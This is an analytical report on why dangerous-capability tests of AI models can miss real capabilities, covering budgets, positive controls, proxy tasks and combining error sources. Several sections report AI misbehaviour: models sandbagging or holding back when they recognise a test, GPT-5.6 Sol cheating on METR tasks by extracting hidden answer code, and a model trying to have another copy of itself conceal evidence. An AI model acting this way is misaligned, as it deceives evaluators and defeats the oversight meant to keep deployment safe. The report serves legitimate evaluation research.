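Larger budgets don't help on every task. On a benchmark of health questions, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, such as by running code or testing an attack. That gives no reason to expect the same gains when a model advises on laboratory work, where feedback takes days. The March study also had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, and it couldn't fully separate the models' contribution from that of the supporting software.

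Testers can check whether the token budget was large enough by plotting the score against it. If the score has levelled off, more tokens alone would probably not have changed the result. If the score is still rising when the test stops, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. In one AISI study of two simulated networks, scores had not levelled off even at 100 million tokens. AISI reports gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, and notes that obtaining them takes no particular technical skill. A developer that clears a model at 10 million tokens on such a task is therefore assuming that attackers will not use a larger budget.

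### Measuring the miss rate with a positive control

A team can't tell from a levelled-off score how often its test misses a real capability. To measure this, it can run the same test on the new model and on a positive control, a model known to have the capability, with the same tools, budget and rule for what counts as a clear result. Ideally the testers don't know which model they are testing, since they might search longer if they knew there was something to find.

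Kaur uses q1 for the chance that the procedure detects a model with the capability, and q0 for the false-alarm rate, which is the chance that it raises an alarm on a model without the capability. The miss probability is 1 − q1. In the running example with 1,000 models, q1 was 69% and q0 was 10%.

Suppose a team runs 20 independent expert campaigns against its control, and 18 find the capability. The estimate of q1 is 0.9, so the estimated miss probability is 10%. But with so few campaigns, the 95% upper bound on the miss probability is about 28%, so a team that reports q1 should also report the number of campaigns.

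The team can then calculate what a clear result is worth:

odds after a clear result = odds before × (1 − q1) / (1 − q0)

In Kaur's example of an expert campaign, q1 is 0.9 and q0 is 0.1, so one clear campaign divides the odds of danger by 9. If the prior probability is 10%, the odds fall from 1:9 to 1:81, a residual probability of 1.2%. If both rates are 0.9, a clear campaign doesn't change the odds. This could happen if the scorer raised an alarm at almost any answer that sounded technical.

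| q1 | q0 | Odds divided by | Residual from a 10% prior | Residual from a 50% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 1.2% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.5 | 6.9% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.8% | 36% |

The first three procedures are equally good at finding a dangerous model, so readers can't tell them apart if a developer publishes only q1. Repeating a poor procedure also adds evidence slowly. By Kaur's figures, five clear campaigns of the kind in the second row provide less evidence than one of the kind in the first.

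To estimate q0, a team needs a model it knows is acceptable. Kaur considers q0 the harder of the two rates to estimate. If the team has only an upper bound on q0, it should use that bound in the formula. This will make the clear result look weaker than it is, which is the safer error.

### When the control is a poor stand-in

The q1 measured on the control applies to the new model only if the test would find the capability about as easily in both. The capability is too easy to detect in a control far above the threshold, and the two models can also differ in other ways.

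A developer may make its control by fine-tuning a model on the dangerous task. This control may show the capability at the first request, whereas the new model needs a long run, good tools and several attempts. The control may also not have been trained to refuse dangerous requests, so the test will detect its capability easily. The new model may refuse, and testers may mistake the refusals for inability. If an older control gains little from extra tokens, a small token budget will look sufficient even when the new model needs a larger one.

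The last row of the table shows the effect of such an error. The team measured a q1 of 0.9 on its control, but the procedure would succeed only half the time against the new model. A clear result therefore divides the odds by 1.8 instead of 9. With a 10% prior, the board would read a residual probability of 1.2% when the correct figure is 5.8%.

Kaur thinks the most serious difference arises when a model behaves differently because it infers that it is being tested. If the control always performs at full ability and the new model does not, the measured q1 is too high for the new model, and the formula overstates the strength of the evidence from a clear result. Testers could improve the match by choosing a control of the same generation, with the same safety training and an ability close to the threshold, but they can't easily build one that holds back in the way an unknown model might.

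### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

Sandbagging means that a model performs below its real ability on a test, whether or not it intends to. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible causes. A dishonest developer could train a model to underperform. Training meant to remove dangerous knowledge might only suppress it. Training meant to stop a model from refusing might replace open refusals with poor answers. A future model might also underperform to reach some goal of its own.

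Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It differs from sandbagging, since a model can recognise a test and still do its best. But awareness would allow a model to hold back in tests and nowhere else.

For at least a year, models have shown some awareness that they are being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers, "I think you're testing me", and that similar remarks appeared in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment. These remarks were more common when the scenario was strange. Anthropic still judged the model safe, but it called the remarks an urgent sign that its scenarios needed to be more realistic. The 13% includes only transcripts in which the model stated its suspicion, so the share in which it suspected a test may be higher.

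Evidence also suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning. The model engaged in more covert behaviour when they removed passages in which it recognised a test, and less when they inserted such passages. The effect was incomplete, and the researchers don't fully know why.

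This experiment measured whether a model misbehaves, not how well it performs a dangerous task. It shows that a model's behavior can depend on whether it takes the situation to be a test, but not that any released model has hidden a dangerous capability. Taylor and colleagues think current models are unlikely to evade even basic monitoring if they sandbag, though they cite work in which models lowered their performance to match weaker models.

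### What Anthropic's 2026 risk reports concede

In its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argues that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One of its supporting claims is that the model cannot undermine the company's alignment assessment (its tests for harmful tendencies), and it discusses evaluation awareness under that claim. METR reviewed two versions of the report. In the first review, METR (2026) disagreed mainly about the assessment's sensitivity, because evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. The assessment had also missed some minor misbehaviour, so METR suspected there was more to find. In the second review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but again asked for a deeper investigation of evaluation awareness.

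Anthropic reported that a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, showed "some concerning hints related to evaluation awareness" and tended to reason about how its answers would be graded. The effects on behaviour appeared modest, but Anthropic considered both trends worth watching.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe and that its ways of measuring this are imperfect, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Anthropic also writes that a model could lower its performance on a dangerous-capability assessment, either because a person told it to or by its own choice. One motive Anthropic considers is improving the model's chances of release or reducing the monitoring it faces.

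Anthropic has responded by building more realistic tests, some of them drawn from transcripts of real internal work. It also maintains arguments that don't depend on realistic tests, such as those based on monitoring models after deployment. Monitoring can catch a missed capability in use, but by then the developer has already decided to release the model.

In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, so the new rating doesn't measure how often models sandbag.

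### An attempt to catch sandbagging models

Taylor and colleagues at AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether skilled evaluators could detect sandbagging in a contest between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests. A hidden password restored their full performance, which showed that they still had the ability. The other three models were benign, but the red team could give them odd habits that might look suspicious. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

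In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but it couldn't train the models. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labeling all three benign models as sandbaggers.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours with the same models and could now train them. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but its number of correct answers rose only to two out of five, while random guessing would have got half right on average.

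Elicitation worked much better. Researchers restored every sandbagging model's full performance by training it on a single correct demonstration of the test task. This training was less useful for identifying sandbagging models, because it sometimes raised the scores of benign models too.

People deciding whether to release a model mainly need to know what it can do, and only secondarily whether it was hiding anything. If training on one demonstration lifts a benign model above the threshold, the extra ability still matters, because an attacker who can fine-tune the model may be able to do the same. The false accusations of sandbagging that lowered the blue team's score are therefore less of a problem in a capability test. Taylor and colleagues recommend that, in the short term, developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging.

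The method works only if the demonstration comes from the task itself. Training on other tasks or against refusals neither removed nor exposed the sandbagging. Testers therefore need a correct solution to show the model, which they can write for a known laboratory procedure but not for a weapon that nobody has designed.

The two results also can't be turned into a detection rate. Taylor and colleagues say they can offer no statistical guarantees, because they had only one blue team and ten models, counting those from an earlier practice game. Even if the five models had been a random sample, two correct answers would be compatible with a true rate from 5% to 85%. They weren't a random sample, because the red team designed them to defeat the blue team, which may have made them harder to detect than models that sandbag by accident. But models locked with a password may be easier to restore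 than models that underperform without having been trained to. The two final sandbaggers also came from one base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and the tests had clear right answers.

### Why repeating the test doesn't help

More trials reduce the miss probability when bad luck is the problem. They do nothing if the model holds back every time. Let s be the chance that a model with the capability holds back in every trial and the testers don't notice. Let p be its success rate when it does its best. If the n trials are otherwise independent, then:

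miss probability = s + (1 − s) × (1 − p)^n

As the team adds trials, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first stays at s, so the miss probability can't fall below s. The table gives the miss probability for a model with a success rate of 1%.

| Trials | s = 0 | s = 5% | s = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36.6% | 39.8% | 49.3% |
| 299 | 5.0% | 9.7% | 24.0% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | 5.0% | 20.0% |

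A team that runs 1,000 trials and ignores sandbagging would report a miss probability of less than 1 in 1,000. If the probability of sandbagging, s, is 5%, the correct figure is 1 in 20.

The same limit weakens repeated expert campaigns. With q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.1, three independent clear campaigns would divide the odds of danger by 9 × 9 × 9, or 729. With a 5% chance that the model holds back in all three, they divide the odds by only about 14.

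Running different kinds of test doesn't help either if the model holds back in all of them. Kaur argues this from a result in information theory. If a model follows one policy whenever it infers that it is being tested, every result reflects that policy, so all the tests together can reveal no more about the model than the policy does.

A model that holds back at random in some trials is a lesser problem, because this only lowers its success rate, and the team can compensate by running more trials. The miss probability has a floor only when the same cause affects every trial. If a model with a 1% success rate held back in four out of five trials, its rate would fall to 0.2%, and the team would need 1,497 trials instead of 299 to reduce the miss probability to 5%.

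To lower s, a team has to change the conditions of the test. It can train the model on demonstrations of the task, search its written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, or make the test harder to tell apart from ordinary use. No study has yet measured how much any of these steps lowers s for a new model, so the team has to estimate s by judgement. If it leaves s out, it is in effect assuming that s is zero.

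### When the model cheats on the test

A model can also make a measurement unreliable by cheating to get a better score. This happened in June when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR uses such results to estimate a 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time.

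METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a flaw in the test or breaks the rules of the task instead of solving it. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. METR then calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

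| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

The three figures differ so widely because nobody knows whether the model could have solved those tasks without shortcuts. The standard method counts the runs with shortcuts as failures, which could hide a real capability because the model might have succeeded without a shortcut. Counting those runs as successes risks a false alarm. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

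This is partly an elicitation problem. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer rules or better-protected tests might have led to more honest attempts.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Its own test added little, so the low residual probability mostly reflects what METR would have believed without the test. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement. It says OpenAI's review of the text changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information.

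Cheating to raise a score is the opposite of sandbagging, but METR's other observations are relevant to the chance that concealment goes undetected. The model showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI had also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

METR finds it reassuring that this misconduct was so open and that OpenAI caught and disclosed it, because more serious tendencies would probably have come to light too. It would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A clean record is therefore hard to interpret, because it could come from a well-behaved model or from one that conceals its misconduct. METR thinks a conventional pre-release test can't distinguish between the two, and that outside evaluators would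 need deep access to the developer's internal systems to do so.

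## Misses caused by testing the wrong task

Testers can miss a dangerous capability by setting the wrong tasks, even if the model does its best and they give it enough trials and computing time. For example, they can't ask a model to help release a real virus, so they use a safe substitute, called a proxy task. If the model fails the proxy task, they conclude that it would also fail at the real one.

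This conclusion needs two assumptions, which *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) examines. The first, threat coverage, is that the evaluators have thought of every way the model could lead to the harm. The second, proxy validity, is that a model that fails the proxy task can't do the dangerous one.

A test might measure whether a model can break into a company's network by writing its own attack software. If the testers never considered that the model could trick employees into revealing their passwords, they lack threat coverage. If they considered only software attacks, but real attackers could succeed by adapting a published tool, the proxy isn't valid, because it requires a skill that attackers don't need. In either case, a dangerous model may fail every trial, however many the testers run.

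### From a danger to a task

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes how testers should turn a general worry into a specific task. Testers start with the decision that the test will inform, then work out who might cause harm and how, which capability would make a critical difference, and what level of it is dangerous.

In one example, an official must decide whether to allow the release of an AI system that might help software developers without security training attack critical infrastructure. The official is worried only about developers who work at these sites. These insiders already know the network, so the testers leave out researching a target from outside. The testers focus on moving between computers inside the network, and one possible threshold is doing this without being detected by standard security software.

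Each choice makes the test more precise but narrows what a clear result covers. The official would learn little from this test about an outsider who needs the model's help to find a way in. Gekker and colleagues accept that evaluators often can't define every threat beforehand, and recommend revising the list while developing the tests.

Even when testers have foreseen the threat, they may struggle to build a valid proxy. Gekker and colleagues discuss a test of whether a model can discover new flaws in software. Testers give the model a program that contains a flaw, but the model may recall the answer from training or find it online. Either would make the model look better at discovery than it is. Testers can cut off its internet access, but real attackers have the internet, so the test may then underestimate what they could do with the model.

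### Declaring and justifying the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. Developers could withhold details that would alert attackers to new threats. If a developer gives no adequate justification, regulators could halt development, just as they could if the tests found an unacceptable danger. For high-risk systems, Barnett and Thiergart want development to continue only if the assumptions hold "with very high probability", but they don't specify a numerical probability.

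As with elicitation, they think developers may be able to defend both assumptions when the danger is misuse by people. Evaluators would need to know the routes to harm as well as the attackers do, which is plausible if the attackers are amateurs but much harder if the attacker is a state with its own specialists.

The assumptions are hardest to defend where an AI system might cause harm on its own initiative. Such a system could find routes to harm that no human has considered, or do the dangerous task without the skills that the proxy tests. In their companion paper, Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model also trained on genetic data, which might identify biological threats that people miss. They add that a model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task may still learn the missing skills from information it comes across while attempting the task.

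Developers often test a model for a milder "precursor" of a dangerous ability and, if it is absent, forecast that the next, larger model will also be safe. This works only if the precursor always appears before the dangerous ability, and early enough for the developer to react. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can currently justify that assumption, because both abilities might arise together from a common cause.

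More recent papers describe the same difficulty. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a trial safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. One unresolved objection to it is that an AI might use strategies with no human equivalent. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) covers an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models lacked the stealth needed to scheme. The reviewers found that the model's low scores could also reflect proxies that were too narrow.

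In this proposal, the case for declaring the assumptions is stronger than the case for the halt. Declaring them takes little effort and gives reviewers specific claims to challenge. The halt would be drastic, since Barnett and Thiergart themselves see no way to justify the assumptions for autonomous systems. A developer of a high-risk system would have to stop or base its safety argument on something other than tests, such as close monitoring of the model.

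A test can still have value when one of its assumptions is uncertain. If experts put the chance of an overlooked route at 5%, the team can add that to its miss probability. Experts can base such a figure for misuse on past attacks and specialist knowledge, but they have almost no record to draw on for autonomous AI, so that figure would be little more than a guess.

### How the format of a test can hide progress

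Testers can choose a sensible subject and still learn too little because of how they ask the questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, measures how well a model can help with failed laboratory experiments on viruses. In one form of the test, the model picks the single correct option, while in the form SecureBio recommends, it must identify every correct statement in a list. With five options, a model that guesses has a 1 in 5 chance of picking the single correct answer but only a 1 in 32 chance of marking all five statements correctly.

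Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, show how much the form of a test can matter. In its April 2025 report on o3, OpenAI used the single-answer form and found no difference between o3 and the earlier o1. SecureBio later tested both models in the recommended form.

| Form of the test | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 59% | 59% |
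| All correct answers | 35% | 44% |

A team that cleared o3 because it scored no higher than its predecessor on the single-answer form would have missed a gain of nine percentage points on the other form. Reed and colleagues suggest that the single-answer form, which is easier, may be saturated, meaning that better models no longer score higher on it. OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole discrepancy. The comparison shows only that the single-answer form could not detect an improvement that the other form detected, and neither score shows that o3 was dangerous.

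The format can also cause a false alarm. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to Google's results for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the virology experts had taken a harder form of the test than the model had. Anyone who compared the two scores directly would overrate the model.

Tests of similar skills can also give conflicting results. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI reported that all the models it compared beat the average human score of 40% on a set of virology troubleshooting questions. It also converted 108 multiple-choice questions about faulty laboratory procedures to short-answer questions, which it considered harder and more realistic. Every model scored below the 42% median of 19 scientists with doctorates on these questions. A team whose threshold was "as good as an expert at fixing experiments" could have reached opposite conclusions from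 the two tests.

### When two proxies for the same danger disagree

Whether the test task is done at a computer or in a laboratory matters even more. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on difficult biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Their accuracy was 4.16 times higher with access to language models than without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Expert scores were available for four of the eight sets of tasks, and novices with language models beat the experts on three of those four.

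Hong and colleagues' laboratory experiment used models of the same period, yet slightly fewer people completed the central tasks with language models than without. The experiment was too small to rule out a substantial benefit, but there are also good reasons to expect laboratory results to differ from benchmark results. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask and may not recognise a wrong answer. Models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and materials for one of the tasks. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because they could watch someone handle cells.

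The laboratory experiment was also a proxy, so it would be a mistake to treat its result as the true measure of danger and discard the other. It was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory with materials supplied and did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project through from start to finish. But they couldn't ask anyone for help or study the subject at home, which made the work harder.

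The more informative proxy depends on the actor. An amateur working alone may be held back mainly by a lack of laboratory skill, which a model that only improves written answers may not fix. A trained technician already has that skill but may need help with planning and design, which computer tasks test more directly. If novices fail in a laboratory, that is weak evidence that the model couldn't help this technician. CSIS similarly recommends that evaluators ask how a model's performance changes a credible path to harm.

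Before relying on a proxy task, testers can partly check whether it predicts performance on the dangerous one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring how similar various tasks are, then testing whether proxy scores predict performance on other safe tasks within a set range of similarity. It suggests requiring an R² above 0.25, meaning that the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in performance. That is a low standard for a release decision, since most of the variation could remain unexplained. Testers also still have to assume that a relationship found among safe tasks extends to the dangerous one.

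### A model of thin testing

Testers may also have many tasks for mild dangers but few for severe ones. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) gives a mathematical model of how such gaps affect the chance of a miss.

The model places all dangers on one scale of severity, y, which runs from 0 to 10 in the examples. The AI system has a true level, y_t, which the testers can't observe. A test for a danger above y_t always comes out negative, so the model has no false alarms.

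Test sensitivity, r(y), is the rate at which the tests detect danger around level y. If r is 0.5 per unit of the scale, tests aimed at a slice 0.1 units wide have about a 5% chance of detecting that the system reaches it. The rate is zero where there are no tests.

The testers' estimate is the highest level of danger that they detect. They miss a crossing of the threshold, y*, if the system is above it but every test between y* and y_t fails to detect this. As with repeated trials, the chance of no detection is the product of the chances for all the slices in between. When the slices become very thin, this product becomes:

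chance of a miss = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y_t

If r is constant over a stretch of the scale, the integral over that stretch is r times the stretch's length. The chance of a miss therefore falls when the tests above the threshold are better or when the system is further beyond it.

Bova and colleagues set the threshold at 5 and consider a system that eventually reaches 10. With modest but even testing, the chance of missing the crossing altogether is just under 10%. When r falls to 0.1 above level 6, as might happen if evaluators lacked the resources to design tests for greater dangers, the chance rises to about 40%. When they also move the threshold up into this thinly tested range, the chance passes 80%. The table uses rates and a higher threshold chosen to reproduce these results.

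| Test sensitivity | Threshold | Calculation | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 throughout | 5 | exp(−0.5 × 5) | 8% |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 5 | exp(−0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 4) | 41% |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 8 | exp(−0.1 × 2) | 82% |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 5 | exp(−2 × 1 − 0.1 × 4) | 9% |

The team in the last row has much better tests just above the threshold, which largely make up for its thin testing higher up. But if this team moved its threshold to 8, its chance of a miss would also be 82%, because its good tests would all be below the threshold and could not show that a model had crossed it.

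Bova and colleagues assumed all these numbers for illustration, and they say r(y) is difficult to infer from real evaluations. A developer therefore can't cite 8% or 41% as the miss probability of an actual test.

The figures also apply only to a system at level 10. In the first row, testing would miss a level 6 system 61% of the time (exp(−0.5)), because far fewer tests lie between its level and the threshold.

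The single scale is the model's weakest feature, since nobody can say whether a skill in virology is more or less severe than one in hacking. The formula also treats detections at different levels as independent. If all the tests use the same poor format or overlook the same route to harm, they will tend to fail together, and the formula will underestimate the chance of a miss.

The model is still useful for deciding where to add tests. A team that tests only around the level its systems have already reached may overlook a sudden jump, while a team that tests only at a distant threshold won't see its systems approaching it. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the testing budget between the two levels. They also warn that competition between developers can leave too little time to build tests for the more severe dangers.

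### The case for harder tests

*Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (Righetti, 2024) describes how a developer can run a series of tests without settling whether a model is dangerous. The model does well on biology questions, but sceptics reply that anyone could have looked up the answers. The developer then tests whether the model can correct faulty laboratory procedures. Even if it can, a layperson might lack the skill to follow its advice. If laypeople then do better with the model in a laboratory experiment, that experiment may have used a virus that is much easier to make than a dangerous one.

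A model's failure on these easier tests is reassuring, but its success is only weak evidence of a dangerous capability. Righetti fears that models will soon match experts on every available test while decision-makers still consider the evidence too weak to justify burdensome precautions. The developer would then dismiss what the tests had detected and release the model as if they had found nothing.

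Righetti therefore wants evaluators to start from the test that would convince people and work backwards. Righetti's proposed "gold standard" is a large randomised experiment in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with AI mentors and half with only the internet. Righetti later worked on Hong and colleagues' experiment, which came closer to this design than earlier public studies but differed from it in several ways.

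| | Righetti's proposal | Hong and colleagues' experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About three months | Eight weeks |
| Laboratory | Set up like a garage laboratory | Fully equipped |
| Equipment and materials | Participants buy them with $50,000 each | Supplied |
| Task | One complete project | Five separate tasks |

Harder tests make an alarm stronger evidence of danger, but they can make an all-clear weaker evidence of safety. In an invented example, an easy test flags 95% of dangerous models and 60% of safe ones, while a hard test flags 60% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. An alarm multiplies the odds of danger by about 1.6 on the easy test (0.95/0.60) and by 12 on the hard one (0.60/0.05). An all-clear divides those odds by 8 on the easy test (0.40/0.05) and by about 2.4 on the hard one (0.95/0.40).

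A team should therefore begin with easier tests and move to harder ones if the model passes them. Once models routinely pass the easy tests, the team has to rely on models failing the hard ones, which is weaker evidence of safety. Removing obstacles that a real attacker would not face, such as a ban on asking other people for help, makes a hard test both more realistic and easier, so failing it is stronger evidence.

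Realistic tests don't always cost more than question sets, although cost is the usual objection to them. METR (2026) puts the cost of the laboratory experiment at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. Most of the experiment's cost is fixed, so adding another AI model is relatively inexpensive. However, each new experiment needs new participants and weeks of laboratory time, while a developer can reuse a set of questions cheaply.

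Time is a more serious obstacle. Hong and colleagues finished their sessions in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* concludes that rigorous long studies don't fit commercial release schedules. It recommends running such experiments separately, ideally every six months, to check whether the quicker benchmarks predict what people can do in a laboratory. Developers could then better interpret benchmark scores before a release, although a new model may be more capable than any in the last experiment. GovAI also identifies a shortage of skilled staff as the main barrier, and expects that studies of how much AI helps experts will be substantially harder to design.

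A realistic test may also be hazardous, because participants could learn how to make something dangerous. Righetti suggests having an expert supervise, using a defective virus that would at worst cause mild, treatable symptoms, and leaving the most dangerous steps to a trusted team working with law enforcement. Hong and colleagues used a harmless virus in a secure laboratory, trained participants in safety and had an advisory board assess the risks of publication. Such precautions make the test less like a real attack, so testers have to judge whether a model that couldn't help people make the harmless virus might still help someone make a dangerous one.

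## Combining the sources of error into one probability

A test detects a dangerous capability only if it uses the right tasks, the model doesn't hold back without being noticed, the testers draw out enough of the model's ability, and they run enough trials. An evaluation team can estimate the chance that each condition holds and multiply the estimates. The running example's miss probability of 31% comes from this calculation.

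| Link | Chance that it holds if all earlier links hold | Chance that the chain holds so far |
|---|---|---|
| Right task | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| No undetected concealment | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Adequate elicitation | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Enough trials | 0.95 | 0.69 |

The figures are invented, although the last one matches the chance that 299 trials will expose a model that succeeds in 1% of them.

The product is exact only if the team judges each link assuming that the earlier ones hold. For the trials, the team should ask whether 299 will be enough if the tasks are suitable, the model is trying and the elicitation is good. Weak elicitation would lower the model's success rate, so 299 trials might then be too few. But the elicitation link already covers that possibility, so an expert who also allowed for it when judging the trials would count it twice.

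If the experts judged each link without assuming anything about the others, the team can't simply multiply the probabilities, but it can still put limits on the miss probability. It is at least the largest single chance of failure (15%) and at most the sum of all four (10% + 5% + 15% + 5% = 35%). Safety engineers call the upper limit the "sum of doubts".

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies both calculations to the claim that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. With illustrative figures for the claim's seven components, multiplying gives 20% confidence and summing the doubts gives zero. By either method, 95% confidence in the claim requires about 99.3% confidence in every component. In the four-link chain, a miss probability of 5% would require about 98.7% at every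 link.

Epidemiologists use similar calculations to find out how likely a surveillance system is to detect a disease. *Relative Contribution of Each Component of the French Ante-Mortem Surveillance System*, a study of bovine tuberculosis, maps every path from infection to test result, multiplies the probabilities along each path, and adds the results for the paths that lead to detection.

Adding paths matters for AI tests too, because a broken link doesn't always cause a miss. Suppose a weakly elicited model still has a 30% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance of detection is then 0.90 × 0.95 × (0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.30), or 73%. The miss probability falls to 27%, so the simple chain somewhat overstates it.

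### Which link to improve first

A team that is unsure of its figures can vary each one over a plausible range while keeping the other three fixed. The ranges here are again invented.

| Link | Range | Miss probability at the low end | Miss probability at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right task | 0.75 to 0.97 | 42% | 26% |
| No undetected concealment | 0.80 to 0.99 | 42% | 28% |
| Adequate elicitation | 0.60 to 0.95 | 51% | 23% |
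| Enough trials | 0.90 to 0.99 | 35% | 28% |

Elicitation matters most in this example because it has the lowest estimate and the widest range. If all four figures are at their low ends, the miss probability is 68%. If all are at their high ends, it is 10%. With a 10% prior and a 10% false-alarm rate, the residual probability would be 7.7% in the first case and 1.2% in the second, compared with 3.7% in the running example.

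Running more trials is the cheapest way to reduce the miss probability. AISI's hacking runs cost about $10 on average at a limit of 50 million tokens, so a run at 10 million would cost about $2 if cost is proportional to the token limit. At that price, raising the number of trials from 299 to 459 costs about $320 more and cuts the miss probability from 31% to 28%. Raising it again to 688 would cost about another $460 but cut the miss probability by less than one more percentage point.

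The team should therefore spend on elicitation after the first 160 extra trials. Giving all 459 runs 50 million tokens would cost about $3,700 more. If this raised the elicitation link from 0.85 to 0.95, the miss probability would fall from 28% to about 20%. The increase to 0.95 is an assumption, which the team could check by plotting scores against the token budget.

Nobody can estimate the cost of reducing the other two sources of error as precisely. Training the model on a demonstration may be an inexpensive way to remove concealment, but better tasks may require months of expert work or a costly laboratory experiment.

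Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking doubts by how much they reduce confidence, how likely they are to be justified, and how much effort it would take to settle them. They also suggest prioritizing doubts that could force large changes. For a capability test, this means reviewing the tasks early, because a team that replaces its tasks has to repeat the elicitation and the trials.

### When two tests share a weakness

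A developer may run a second test, hoping it will catch what the first one missed. *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) compares using several safety arguments to using several versions of the same software. If two tests each miss 31% of dangerous models and fail independently, both miss only 9.6% of them (0.31 × 0.31).

Real tests often fail together. Suppose both use the same tasks, and a model that holds back in one also holds back in the other. The chance that both shared links hold is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%. In the remaining 14.5% of cases, both tests miss the capability. When the shared links do hold, each test still has a 19.25% chance of a miss (1 − 0.85 × 0.95), so both miss 3.7% of the time. The combined miss probability is:

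0.145 + 0.855 × 0.037 = 17.7%

This is almost twice the figure from multiplying.

| Links that the tests share | Both tests miss | Lowest miss probability with any number of such tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 0% |
| Right task and no concealment | 17.7% | 14.5% |
| Right task, no concealment and elicitation | 27.5% | 27.3% |

To learn more from another test, the team should change the parts of the testing process that are most likely to fail. For example, it could ask a different group to write tasks for another route to the same harm, or have outside testers build their own tools.

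Often nobody knows how much two pieces of evidence overlap. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) recommend calculating the extremes to see whether the difference is important. In their example, two arguments each give 49% confidence in a claim. Together they give 74% if they are independent, but the correct figure could be as low as 49% if they settle the same concerns, or as high as 98% if they settle entirely different ones. Similarly, if two tests each have a 31% chance of missing a dangerous capability, the chance that both miss it could be anywhere from zero to 31%.

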